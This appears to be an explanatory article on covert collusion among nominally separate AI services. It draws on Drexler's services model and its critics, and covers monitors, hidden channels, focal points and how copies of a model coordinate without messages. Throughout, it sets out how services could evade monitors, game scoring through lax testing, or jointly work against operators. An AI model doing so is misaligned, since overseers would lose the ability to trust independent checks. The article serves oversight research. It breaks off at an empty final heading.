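# Covert coordination among nominally separate AI services

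## What is covert coordination between separate AI services?

Covert coordination among AI services occurs when AI systems that an operator runs as separate services act together in a way their overseers do not recognise. A service here is an AI system deployed for one kind of task, with its own inputs, outputs and permissions, such as a translator or a program that reviews code. The subject matters mainly because some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by building many such services instead of one general-purpose agent. Their safety case depends on the limits of each service, and services that coordinate covertly could together do what those limits were meant to prevent, even if each service stays within its own.

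### The services model

The fullest version of the proposal comes from K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued against a picture then common in writing on AI risk, in which general intelligence arrives as a single agent that improves itself and plans over the long term. He proposed "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a pool of systems that each do one kind of task. Some of these systems build and test new services when a need comes up that the pool doesn't cover. The pool as a whole is general, though no single service has to be. Drexler (2018), in a talk of the same title, explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS takes the place of "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

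Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translation system takes in text and returns text, and may draw on chemistry, history and psychology to do so well. Drexler is content for it to know as much as possible, because the job still ends when the translation does. Such a service can be extremely capable and still be bounded, meaning that its designers limit its task, information, resources and running time. Drexler's own list covers purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permissible side-effects, and the talk adds time.

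A long-standing worry about AI agents is that almost any long-term goal gives an agent reason to keep itself running and gather resources. Drexler replies that limiting a system's task makes it safer, because a system with a short, closed task gains nothing from doing either, and training that penalizes wasted effort will tend to remove such behavior.

### Three services in one company

For example, a software company might run three services: one writes code, one tests it and one approves its release to customers.

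| Service | May do | May see | A run ends when it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | edit the program | the request, the program, the names of failed tests | submits a change |
| Testing | run tests on a copy of the program | the change, the tests | files a pass or fail report |
| Release | publish a change or refuse it | the request, the coding service's note on the change, the test report | decides |

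The company does not need to trust any one of these services very much, provided they are actually separate. Drexler points out that independent review and adversarial testing depend on having independent evaluators and testers. Suppose, for illustration, that the testing service misses one bad change in ten, and so does the release service. If their misses are unrelated, one bad change in a hundred reaches customers. If the release service approves whatever the testing service passed, one in ten reaches customers, and the second check only adds delay.

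Drexler makes a related point against treating any group of AI systems as a single agent. An operator who has several systems can question one about another. This advantage of the services model depends on how independent the answers are, and giving the systems separate names and permissions does not by itself make their answers independent. Drexler argues that designers can readily prevent collusion, but he accepts that services will often interact in perverse ways no one intended.

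### How a release that no one authorised gets through

Things can go wrong in this company without any coordination. Suppose a manager asks for a faster checkout page. The coding service, which is allowed to edit the program, speeds up the page by storing customers' addresses where the page can read them quickly. The testing service checks the loading time and the order totals. No test covers how long the company keeps addresses, so the testing service reports a pass. The release service publishes the change because it has a pass report and a note that matches the request. The company now holds data that no manager agreed to hold, even though every service did only what its row of the table allows.

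Software engineers have known about this kind of problem since at least the 1990s, under names such as feature interaction. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes it as what happens when components that engineers validated separately combine to make the whole system behave unsafely.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) offers a formal version. Let one agent hold capability *a* and another hold capability *b*, and let a forbidden capability *c* require both:

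*a* AND *b* → *c*

Neither agent can reach *c* alone, but together they can. A safety map whose arrows each link one capability to one other will miss this danger, because reaching *c* requires both *a* and *b*. In the company example, the requirement combines a change, a pass report and an approval. The paper's deliberately minimal counterexample shows that checking each part separately gives no formal guarantee about the whole, though it doesn't establish how often real systems fail this way.

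The obvious remedy is to check the whole group, but this is hard to do completely. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can predict in general whether an agent built from a language model and a general computing device will run a dangerous program. If context and running time are finite, as they are for a bounded service, the question can be answered in principle, but it is PSPACE-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. They also conclude that agents proven safe alone can behave unsafely in a group. These results concern perfect verification in the worst case. The company can still test its three services together, and it would probably have caught the address store if it had thought to look.

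### Collusion, channels and monitors

Collusion is coordination between systems that serves an aim their operators did not give them and that harms the operators' aim or a third party. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) use a similar definition in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, in which agents collude when they coordinate in ways that depart from the designer's intended rules, at the expense of the system's objectives. The definition has to mention harm because services routinely coordinate for legitimate reasons, as when a test report is used to influence the release service.

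A channel is any path by which one service can affect another, such as a message, a shared file or a published price. A channel is covert if it carries information when it was meant to carry none, or if it carries information other than what its designers intended. In the company, the coding service receives the names of failed tests so that it can repair its work. It can also gradually learn from those names what the tests look for.

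A monitor is a person or program that inspects what services send or do and can block or report it. Motwani and colleagues also allow for a combination of the two, and they distinguish monitors by what they can access. Some can read only the messages, while others can also inspect each agent's internal state. Monitors may be passive and only watch, or active and able to insert their own messages or, with enough access, alter the agents. Whether coordination is covert therefore depends on the monitor. Coordination that leaves no trace in the messages may be visible to a monitor that can inspect the agents' internal state.

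### Three forms of collusion

In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) classifies collusion by where the evidence of it lies and tests the distinction in a simulated market where sellers value each item at 80 and buyers value it at 100. Any price in between leaves both sides better off, and sellers can keep it near 100 by not undercutting one another.

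If two sellers agree in their messages to hold their prices, they are colluding openly, and a monitor that reads the messages can see the evidence. The monitor may still fail to report it. In Denamganaï's experiment, a monitor that read only one seller's messages reported no collusion in any of 50 markets, including those where that seller plainly stated its intention.

The two sellers might instead share a private convention for reading messages that the monitor doesn't know. One seller makes what looks like an ordinary remark about the market, and its partner reads it as an instruction. The other sellers and the monitor see only the remark. If the convention is secure, Denamganaï argues, no monitor limited to the messages can do better than chance, so the evidence has to come from what the partner does next.

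Shared incentives can produce the same high prices without any revealing messages. If both sellers are rewarded according to their combined profit, each has its own reason not to undercut the other. The sellers have nothing to arrange, so their messages can stay neutral. A monitor that reads the messages won't detect anything, and neither will one that tracks how the other seller reacts to them.

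All three forms could occur in the software company. The coding service could openly ask the testing service to skip a slow test. Or the coding service's notes could look routine, while the testing service has come to respond to something in them by testing less. Or the company could score all three services on releases per week, so that leniency raises every service's score and none of them has to mention it. Real cases may well combine these forms. In Denamganaï's market, the sellers who used a private convention also had a bonus tied to their combined profit.

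### Signs that a group is acting as one agent

Coordination is a matter of degree, and Drexler concedes that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems. He also says that the conditions under which coupled services might start to behave like agents need further study. An operator can watch for three signs that limits have failed for the group even though they still hold for each service.

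A coordinating group pools information that its members are not allowed to share. Drexler observes that a component cannot pass on what it does not have, however it encodes its messages. Information that designers keep from every service therefore stays out of the group, unless the services can infer it. Information that one service holds and another is not allowed to see is less secure, because only the limits on the channels between them protect it. For example, the coding service is not allowed to see the company's tests, but after receiving several hundred lists of failures it may know roughly what they check. It can then write code that suits the tests better than it suits the request.

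Another sign is that the services pursue an aim none of them was assigned. Nobody at the company told any of the three services to get as many changes as possible past review. If changes still get smaller, blander and easier to pass each month while customers report more faults, the services are jointly pushing towards that aim.

The group's effort may also outlast each member's time limit. Every run in the table ends, but a coding run can leave a comment in the program, and the next run will read it and carry on from there. Drexler's design relies on fixed systems that keep no memory from one problem to the next, and on control over what gets stored. Shared storage can undo these protections even if every run stays within its time limit.

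Each of these signs is weak evidence on its own, because any well-run production line also passes information along and keeps working after each worker goes home. The signs are suspicious when the information was off limits and the continuing work serves a goal that no operator set.

### Why no plot is needed

None of the three signs requires a service to have a plan, or any representation of the group it belongs to. Motwani and colleagues show why with a little algebra. Write an agent's objective as *J* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is its main goal and *h* covers the conditions on how it may pursue that goal. Now compare regular behaviour, open collusion and secret collusion. Suppose that collusion of either kind raises *g*, and that *h* falls only when a monitor catches the agents colluding. Secret collusion then has the higher *g* and loses nothing on *h*, so

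*J*(secret) > *J*(regular)

Motwani and colleagues also rank regular behaviour above open collusion. That ranking requires the penalty for being caught to exceed the gain from colluding, which is easy to assume but not quite guaranteed by their two stated conditions. The inequality that matters here holds without that assumption. Training that increases *J* will favour secret collusion wherever it is available, and they stress that this requires no "intent" to deceive, only an objective that fails to capture what the designers wanted. If the testing service is scored on accepted releases, minus a penalty for each lapse the monitor catches, lax testing that the monitor misses will score higher than honest testing.

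Evidence from much simpler systems gives some support to this. Motwani and colleagues cite work by Calvano and colleagues in which basic learning programs came to collude with no explicit channel between them. They also cite Abada and Lambin, who suggest that such collusion may result from the programs' imperfect exploration of their options and owe little to sophistication. If they are right, operators still have reason to worry, because collusion can appear in systems too simple to scheme.

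Drexler uses the word "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light, for aims that belong to a system but to none of its parts. People keep useful software and discard what is faulty, so the whole stock of software drifts towards its own survival, though no program in it seeks to survive. He rightly warns against reading a will into this, which would be like crediting an economy with one. At the company with three services, if leniency creeps in because it scores well, investigators won't find a service that decided to lower the standard and will need to examine the scoring instead.

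## Can keeping AI systems separate stop very capable ones from colluding?

A company can fix leniency caused by its scoring by changing the scores. The problem is harder if its services are far more capable than its staff and can work out for themselves that they would gain by acting together. Drexler believes that operators can prevent this by arranging the systems well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, who led it at the time, doubt that any arrangement will work once the systems are capable enough. Their exchange, mostly from 2019 to 2022, consists of arguments, with no experiments on either side.

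### Drexler's conditions

Drexler is considering a case where people would like to use superintelligent question-answering systems, or "oracles", to work on AI safety itself, but can't trust any one oracle's answers. They could ask other oracles to check those answers. The usual objection is that the checkers would side with the first oracle against the humans, so adding checkers achieves nothing.

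Drexler replies that a group of systems can be trustworthy even if none of its members is. He allows that each system may have incentives to deceive and collude, but he assumes that developers can build oracles that answer well and can control what information reaches each one during development and use. Several of his conditions depend on the assumption about information.

His 2019 report pairs five conditions that help colluders with five that hinder them. A version he posted online in 2022 adds a pair about communication.

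| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| few systems have to take part | many systems have to take part |
| a partial group is enough | a single defector ruins the scheme |
| the systems share histories and goals | their histories differ and their goals may conflict |
| any two systems can communicate freely | information flows through a few limited channels |
| the systems decide repeatedly and can see what the others did | each system decides once and sees little of what the others do |
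| all of them know these circumstances, and know that the others do | they lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Running more systems helps the operator only if the scheme needs all of them. Otherwise, each added system is another potential partner. Suppose that each system has a one in ten chance of being willing to collude, that any two willing systems are enough, and that the unwilling ones say nothing. The chance of finding at least two willing systems is 8% with five systems, 61% with 20, and 97% with 50.

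One reader of the 2022 version raised a similar objection, arguing that authoritarian rulers purge their inner circles to keep them small because a plotter in a large circle can more easily gather enough allies for a coup. Drexler answered that even among humans, defectors make large conspiracies harder. Both points can be true, since a coup needs only a critical mass, while getting a false answer past a panel needs every member's silence if any member can expose it. Drexler wants panels of diverse critics in which any one member could disrupt the deception. The software company could create such a panel by letting any failed test block a release. If it instead added nine testing services and released on a majority vote, a colluding majority could get a bad change released. However, giving every tester a veto would also let an overcautious one block good changes.

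Differences between systems can make collusion harder. Systems with different histories are less likely to share blind spots, and they have no ready-made convention for reading one another's messages. A plan that suits one may be worthless to another. Designers can also give systems opposed tasks, so that one proposes an answer and another succeeds only by finding faults in it. Rewarding systems for exposing others is one way to create the conflict of goals Drexler wants. He doesn't list it as a separate condition, but he does mention auditors, competitors and red teams (groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses). As a comment on *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points out, a monitor with unflattering information about an agent has to cooperate with either the agent, by staying quiet, or the operator, by reporting it. Rewarding accurate reports makes reporting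 more attractive.

AI systems can't coordinate if they first need to learn something new from each other and no channel carries that information, so limiting communication can keep them from making a plan. Designers can also withhold a shared clock, which makes it hard for systems to act at the same moment or in a careful sequence.

Repeated interaction can support cooperation even between parties with conflicting interests, because each can return a favour or punish a betrayal. A fixed model that starts every problem with no memory of the last one can do neither, and it can't find out whether its partner kept a bargain. Drexler observes that engineers already have a reason to use fixed models, because they give stable results. Operators can also save a system's state and run it again on altered inputs to see what else it would have done. A system that can't tell a rerun from the real task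 can't safely keep its dishonest answers for the real one.

Lack of shared knowledge makes it difficult for a system to plan around the others. An oracle that doesn't know who will check its answer can't tailor the answer to that checker. Lack of shared knowledge is probably the hardest condition to meet with language models, since they learn from a large share of everything people have written, including discussions of how to oversee AI. Drexler responds that losing one mechanism for some systems doesn't remove the other mechanisms.

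He argues that the right-hand column mostly describes good engineering. Developers who want reliable answers will ask several different systems for proposals, use different critics, and give each system only the information its task needs. If so, resistance to collusion takes little extra effort.

### How much protection does independence give?

Suppose each of *n* systems independently declines to collude with probability *p*, and one refusal exposes the scheme. The scheme survives only if nobody declines:

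*P*(survival) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1, each system is willing to collude nine times out of ten, so five systems keep the scheme going with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That probability falls to 12% for 20 systems and 0.5% for 50.

Some of the protection depends on the assumption that operators notice and believe every refusal. If they notice and believe only half, each system's chance of exposing the scheme drops from 0.1 to 0.05, and the scheme's chance of surviving among 20 systems rises from 12% to 36%. Most of the protection, though, comes from the systems making their choices independently. The table below keeps the average refusal rate at one in ten and changes only how the systems' choices relate to one another.

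| How the systems choose | 5 systems | 20 systems | 50 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| Alike if they share one of three base models | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| All alike | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Independently, but nobody refuses in half of all situations, and each refuses with probability 0.2 in the rest | 66% | 51% | 50% |

If all the systems make the same choice, the operator has a one-in-ten chance of catching the scheme, however many systems it runs. Fifty services built on three base models give it three separate one-in-ten chances, provided that services on the same base always agree and the three bases choose independently. In the bottom row, the systems are inclined to collude in the same situations even though they don't copy one another, and adding more systems doesn't help in those situations.

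Correlation also makes rewards for exposing a scheme less effective. Suppose one of the 20 systems values a successful scheme at 10. If the other 19 choose independently, the probability that they all stick with the scheme is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, so joining is worth about 1.35 on average, less than a reward of 2 for exposing it. If the system instead expects the other 19 to choose as it does, joining is worth the full 10, and the reward is far too small.

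Drexler insists on diversity to try to keep operators in the table's top row. He accepts that identical copies will give identical, possibly deceptive answers to the same question, and says that for some purposes designers must treat many copies as one source of information. His prediction that good engineering would supply diversity anyway has held up less well. Commercial AI has come to rely on a small number of general foundation models, and many nominally different services are the same model with different instructions. Operators can still buy checkers from rival developers, but rival models learn from much of the same text, so switching suppliers may remove less of the correlation than it seems to.

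### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the 2022 version of Drexler's argument. Suppose 20 systems are all much smarter than their operators, and all do better by cooperating with one another than by betraying one another. He thought it took some hubris to imagine that the operators could still get them to betray one another. The systems aren't aiming for the outcome the humans want, and they may find a strategy that no human considered. Even if they find none, they can still use the obvious strategy of cooperating with one another.

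In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky starts by warning against assuming that AI will level off near human ability. His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing itself. He concludes that any set of sufficiently capable systems can probably act as one agent, even if people believe they are playing the systems against each other.

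AI systems can collude without having the same goals. Suppose two systems each have the goal of controlling a resource that the operators hold, and each values getting it at 1 and not getting it at 0. If either one exposes the other, the operators keep the resource and both systems get 0. If they take it together and toss a coin for it, each has an expected value of 0.5, so the deal is better for both even though they are competing for the same resource.

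The deal loses its appeal only if each system counts the other's win as its own loss. The coin toss is then worth half of 1 plus half of −1, which is 0, so neither system gains by joining. Yudkowsky accepted that exactly opposite goals might give at least one of the two systems a reason to defect. But he doubted that developers could instil such goals, because present training methods give them so little control over what a system ends up wanting.

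This is a problem for adversarial design, because a critic whose goal differs from the proposer's won't necessarily oppose the proposer. But exposure was worth 0 only because the operators offered nothing for it. If they offer a reward worth more than 0.5, and the system believes it will receive that reward, exposure becomes the better choice.

Each system also has to expect the other to keep the bargain. Yudkowsky suggested that a system could model a range of possible partners and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that very capable systems would settle on the same best methods of reasoning and so could predict one another without contact. On both arguments, capability itself moves systems from the top row of the table above towards "all alike".

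In principle, humans could also join such a bargain, and a system with partly human-friendly goals would have reason to prefer them as partners. Yudkowsky answered that humans can't model these systems well enough to know which promises to trust. If they could, he added, they could negotiate with a single AI and wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of several.

He also worried that AIs that look for one another's deceptions have to be good at reasoning about minds and deceit, the skill he would least like a dangerous system to have. He thought it much safer, though still very unlikely to work, to build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts reasoning about minds at all.

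### Who has to prove what?

Drexler anticipated part of this in a footnote to his 2019 report. He grants the worst case, in which almost isolated superintelligent systems deduce that others like them exist and adopt a way of making decisions that leads them to collude. But he argues that such systems would also deduce that different kinds of systems exist, including adversarial judges and competitors, and would correctly conclude that collusion is risky or infeasible.

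That conclusion follows only if the judges would refuse. If the judges are also open to a bargain, a clever system will deduce that instead, and its cleverness will help the colluders. So the footnote gives a reason for capable systems to respect a good arrangement, but it can't show that the arrangement is good.

Drexler also objects to where his critics place the burden of proof. He agrees with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that the case for robust collusion rested on many unstated assumptions and that he had yet to see it made explicitly. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Drexler said that dismissing promising approaches "calls for something like a theorem", and that generic claims about smart entities fell short of one. He claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so one failed arrangement doesn't refute him. His critics would have to show that all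 or nearly all arrangements fail.

Yudkowsky granted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would contain a defector, but said that what matters is which systems people can actually produce with current training methods before it is too late. This leaves Drexler's formal point intact but makes it much less useful in practice. The possibility that some arrangements of many systems might work is enough to justify more research on them, but a company about to rely on 20 particular services needs evidence about those 20. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model*, a later post by Drexler, fairly said that collusion is neither guaranteed nor ruled out.

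The two men were closer on less capable systems. Yudkowsky said he could believe that relatively weak systems might be kept from cooperating, but asked how anyone could use them to prevent disaster when stronger ones arrived six months later. Drexler called this the key question. He proposed using bounded systems for engineering design, strategic planning and adversarial testing, so that people could build defences strong enough to limit the effect of anything later systems planned. By this stage they were arguing mainly about whether separation would work for long enough, and at a high enough level of capability, to be useful.

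### Does splitting a system lose the intelligence?

Soares objected to the services model itself. In a 2022 survey of other people's alignment plans, he predicted that splitting AI into services would have one of two results. Either the services would fail to capture "the heart of intelligence" and be too weak to matter, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem by itself. He said he was answering an imaginary version of Drexler, and he apologised in advance for any misreading.

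His prediction comes from what he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI system will at some point become capable across many new domains quite suddenly, while whatever made it safe fails to carry over. He thinks separate services that avoid this point don't solve the problem, because somebody else's undivided system will reach it and "end the world" before people using the services can prevent it.

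Drexler replied that the objection mixes up two claims. The services model describes how people might organise AI work. In the argument about collusion, he claims only that collusion among intelligent systems is fragile under conditions that operators can easily create, without assuming that anyone has limited the systems' intelligence. His example of a translation service is bounded by its task, not by its knowledge. In his later essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he adds that specialised models directed by other models can outperform a single model, because packing all knowledge into one would be impractically expensive.

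I find it hard to

 see how this meets the second half of Soares's objection. A service that is dangerous by itself needs no partner, so preventing collusion doesn't contain it. What contains it in Drexler's design is that an oracle can only answer questions, and that other systems examine the answers before anyone acts on them. The protection weakens once operators let a service send messages, spend money or run programs directly, because it can then do harm before a critic has seen anything.

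### Large ensembles and two-player games

David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, takes a position between the two camps in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft he has since described as largely outdated. He finds Drexler convincing that operators can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this takes careful design and large ensembles. For an unconstrained game between two players, he sides with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the players become more superintelligent.

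His example of a two-player game is debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the better answer. Debate meets several of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. Only two systems have to agree, each sees everything the other says, and they may be copies of one model. With *p* = 0.1, a scheme survives 81% of the time if the two debaters choose independently and 90% of the time if they always choose alike.

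Debate has the advantage that one debater wins only if the other loses. By the coin-toss calculation, debaters with exactly opposed goals should have nothing to gain from a deal. Davidad's pessimism therefore makes most sense if the debaters want something besides winning, such as influence over what happens after the debate. If training gave them no such aim, two players might be enough.

Davidad also limits what colluders could achieve. In his architecture, some AI systems only suggest where a proof-checking program should look next. A bad suggestion slows the program but can't make it accept a false proof, so even if all these systems colluded, they would have little influence over the result. To judge the state of the world, he would combine many estimators in a way that allows for error, which makes it harder for a few of them to distort the combined estimate.

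Davidad answers Soares in similar terms. The planner is the part with "enough AGI" to be dangerous, and a formal checker compares its plans with a specification that people have agreed on. This requires people to write an adequate specification and an accurate enough model of the world, which is very hard. Davidad accepts that his plan bypasses the problem of building an AI to which humanity could defer forever, and he offers it as a stopgap.

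### Which disagreements could experiments settle?

The easiest premise to test is that systems refuse independently. An experimenter can offer many systems the same chance to collude and record which ones refuse, but looking only at pairs isn't enough. Two independent systems that each accept 90% of the time will both accept in 81% of trials. In the bottom row of the correlation table, where half of all situations tempt everyone, both accept in 82%. An experimenter could easily miss that difference, but with 50 systems, the chance that all of them accept is 0.5% in the first case and 50% in the second. A useful test therefore has to cover many situations and record how the whole group responds in each.

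Experimenters can also test whether a refusal to collude leads to exposure. They can plant a scheme, count how many systems decline to join, and then count how many of those report it to someone who acts on the report. By varying the reward for reporting, they can find out how large it must be to make reporting worthwhile, and whether larger rewards produce false accusations. They could use the same set-up to measure how much protection an operator gains by mixing models from different developers, and how much performance it gives up.

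Experiments can only partly show how capability affects collusion. If successive generations of models refuse less often, or in increasingly similar patterns, that would support Yudkowsky, while stable or growing differences between models would support Drexler. Neither trend would establish what happens far above human ability, and a system that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

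The dispute stems from a disagreement about what capable systems are. Yudkowsky's argument applies to systems that care about outcomes beyond their current task, since only they have something to gain from a bargain. Drexler thinks the range of intelligent systems is much wider than that, and points to language models, whose basic training rewards predicting text rather than achieving results in the world. That example has become weaker as developers train models to complete long tasks. Researchers can check whether systems trained on bounded tasks pursue aims beyond those tasks, although finding no such aims is weaker evidence than finding one.

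Experiments can't settle in advance whether bounded systems would protect people well enough before someone builds an unbounded one. The answer depends on how fast the technology moves and what developers choose to build. Soares and Drexler still disagree most on this question.

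## How can services coordinate without exchanging messages?

Limiting communication, as Drexler recommends, stops any plan that requires a message, but some kinds of coordination don't require one. Two friends who lose each other in a crowded station can often meet again without phoning, because each goes where the other is likely to look. AI services may be able to do the same. This is easier for services that run on the same model, because each can predict what the other will do by considering what it would do itself.

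### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of coordination in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City without having arranged it beforehand. The most popular answers were Grand Central Station and noon, though many other places and times would have worked just as well. Schelling called answers like Grand Central and noon focal points, meaning options that parties pick independently because each expects the others to find them obvious.

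The coordination index measures how well a group does this. It is the chance that two agents drawn at random from the group made the same choice. If *m* out of *n* agents pick a particular option, the first agent drawn picked it with probability *m*/*n*, and the second then matches with probability (*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1). Adding up over all the options gives

CI = Σ *m*(*m* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Suppose ten agents choose among three options, and six pick one, three pick another and one picks the last. Then

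CI = (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 36/90 = 0.4

Agents choosing at random among three options would match a third of the time, so this group's match rate of 0.4 is only slightly better than chance. Dividing 0.4 by one-third gives a normalised index of 1.2, where 1 is chance and 3, the number of options, is perfect agreement.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon et al., 2026) used the normalised index to compare more than 20 language models with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, whose answers came from an earlier experiment. Each question offered a short list, such as five years or five prizes. The task was to pick an option in one version, to guess a partner's pick in another, and to choose the same option as a partner in a third. The table gives average scores for picking and matching without hints about how to choose, for people and for the larger models in Meta's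 Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families.

| City and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When people were free to choose whatever they liked, their answers varied almost at random, and they converged only when they had a reason to. The models tended to give the same answers even without being asked to match. On a question about prizes, they matched slightly more often when matching was not the task (2.80) than when it was (2.71). People reached 4.33 when asked to match, mostly by choosing money. An operator who looks for attempts to coordinate could therefore miss a good deal of agreement that arises without them.

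The comparison with people is less reliable for Nottingham. In the scores above, Llama did better than people at matching, but elsewhere the paper reports that people did better than models from a single family at both guessing and matching.

The models also converged on different answers than people did. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice mostly said 2000, while models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Often the models took the first item on the list and explained that another language model would probably do the same. When Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from people with answers from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the matching score was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham than with people alone. A human monitor may therefore guess wrongly where services will converge. Shuffling the options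 separately for each service should at least stop them from coordinating by picking the first item.

Larger models generally coordinated better, but reasoning more before answering didn't reliably help. When set to high reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league.

Focal points can also help parties whose interests conflict, like the two systems in the coin-toss bargain. Aharon and colleagues tested this with a board game in which two players, without communicating, each assign every disc to themselves or the other player. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Pairs of people earned about 51 points between them. When a language model played with recorded human choices, the pair earned about 61, and both sides did better. Two players programmed to be greedy lost about 42.

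These menus have only a handful of options, and services that wanted to collude would usually have many more to choose from. According to *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026), agreeing on a scheme is now a greater obstacle to hidden communication than building one.

### Why copies are a special case

Two copies of a model that receive the same input have the same probability of giving each possible answer. Their answers can still differ, because language models usually generate text partly at random and each copy samples separately. If the model picks one of two options 90% of the time, two copies agree in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). If it picks each option equally often, they agree half the time. Copies match reliably when one answer is much more likely than the others, or when the operator turns the randomness off.

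Suppose the software company's coding and testing services run on the same model. The coding service tries out its new checkout page with orders for £10 and £100. The testing service can't see this, but it also picks £10 and £100, so both miss an error that affects only orders with odd pence. The company has lost the independence that made a second check worth having, although this isn't collusion, since neither service aimed to coordinate.

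Copies do badly when they need to choose differently. If two copies each independently pick the first of two jobs with probability *p*, they end up with different jobs with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than half. Similarly, *The Symmetry Trap* proves that when a game rewards learning agents for choosing differently, agents that start out identical settle into a symmetric pattern that leaves them worse off. Colluders who have to divide up customers or tasks would run into this problem. But services usually have different roles and instructions, which may be enough to decide who does what.

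### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Suppose two rival shops each use an AI service to set prices. Both services are copies of one model with the same instructions, and each sets its price once, without seeing the other's. The table shows the first shop's profit, followed by the second's.

| | Second shop prices high | Second shop prices low |
|---|---|---|
| First shop prices high | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
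| First shop prices low | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each shop earns more by pricing low, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both price high than if both price low. Customers are better off if both price low.

Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about. The services run separately, so pricing high does nothing to make the other one price high. If the other prices high with probability *q*, the two options are worth, on average,

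high: 3*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*)

low: 3.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*)

The low price is worth 0.5 more whatever *q* is, so a service that follows causal decision theory should choose it even if it knows its rival is a copy.

Evidential decision theory judges an act by the outcome one should expect on learning that one has chosen it. For a copy, its own choice is evidence about the other copy's choice. If the two choose alike with probability *c*, the options are worth

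high: 3*c* + 1.5(1 − *c*)

low: 2*c* + 3.5(1 − *c*)

The high price earns more whenever *c* is greater than two-thirds. With exact copies and no randomness, *c* is 1, and the high price earns 3 rather than 2.

Causal and evidential decision theorists accept the same facts about the copies but disagree about whether the correlation is a reason to act. A causal theorist says that the correlation comes from the training that produced both copies, which today's choice can't change. On this view, a service that prices high because doing so is evidence that its rival will too gives up 0.5. Evidential theorists point out that copies that follow the causal theorist's reasoning earn 2 each, while copies that price high earn 3. The causal theorist can answer that each of the poorer copies would have earned only 1.5 by pricing high, because its rival was pricing low anyway.

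Yudkowsky and Soares proposed another approach, functional decision theory, in which a decision is the output of a procedure. If both copies run the same procedure, its output determines what both do, so exact copies should price high. Evidential decision theory leads to the same recommendation in this case, but for a different reason.

The argument for the high price depends on both copies facing the same decision. An operator can therefore weaken it, without settling any of this, by giving the copies different decisions to make. A coding service and a testing service may share a model, but they have different instructions and see different information, so one service's choice is weaker evidence of what the other will choose.

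### Programs that read each other's code

Even a causal decision theorist has a reason to price high if doing so would change the other side's price. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how this can happen in a single round with no messages. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. Suppose both players submit this rule:

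*If the other program's text is identical to mine, price high. Otherwise, price low.*

Both players price high and earn 3. A player who switches to any other program faces a low price and earns at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch.

This rule is fragile, since one extra space in the text breaks the cooperation. Mihály Barasz and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, found a sturdier version in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When two FairBots meet, it looks as if each will wait for the other forever.

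Löb's theorem, a result in logic, breaks the deadlock. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" can also prove *S*. Let *S* be "both FairBots cooperate". If *S* were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and *S* would be true. The system can carry out this reasoning, so by the theorem it can prove *S*. The FairBots find the proof and cooperate. They needn't be written the same way. A FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its formal system proves only true statements.

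This formalizes Yudkowsky's suggestion that systems could cooperate by modelling one another. The guarantee holds only if each program can read the other, the code it reads is the code that runs, and it has time to find the proof.

The behaviour of a service built on a language model depends on billions of numerical weights as well as its instructions, and nobody knows how to prove a statement such as "this service will price high" about such a service. A service that knows its partner runs on the same model with the same instructions can make something like Tennenholtz's comparison of texts, but it can't verify that its partner will reciprocate. The operator can prevent even this comparison by not telling services which models the others use.

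### Two sellers who use the same model

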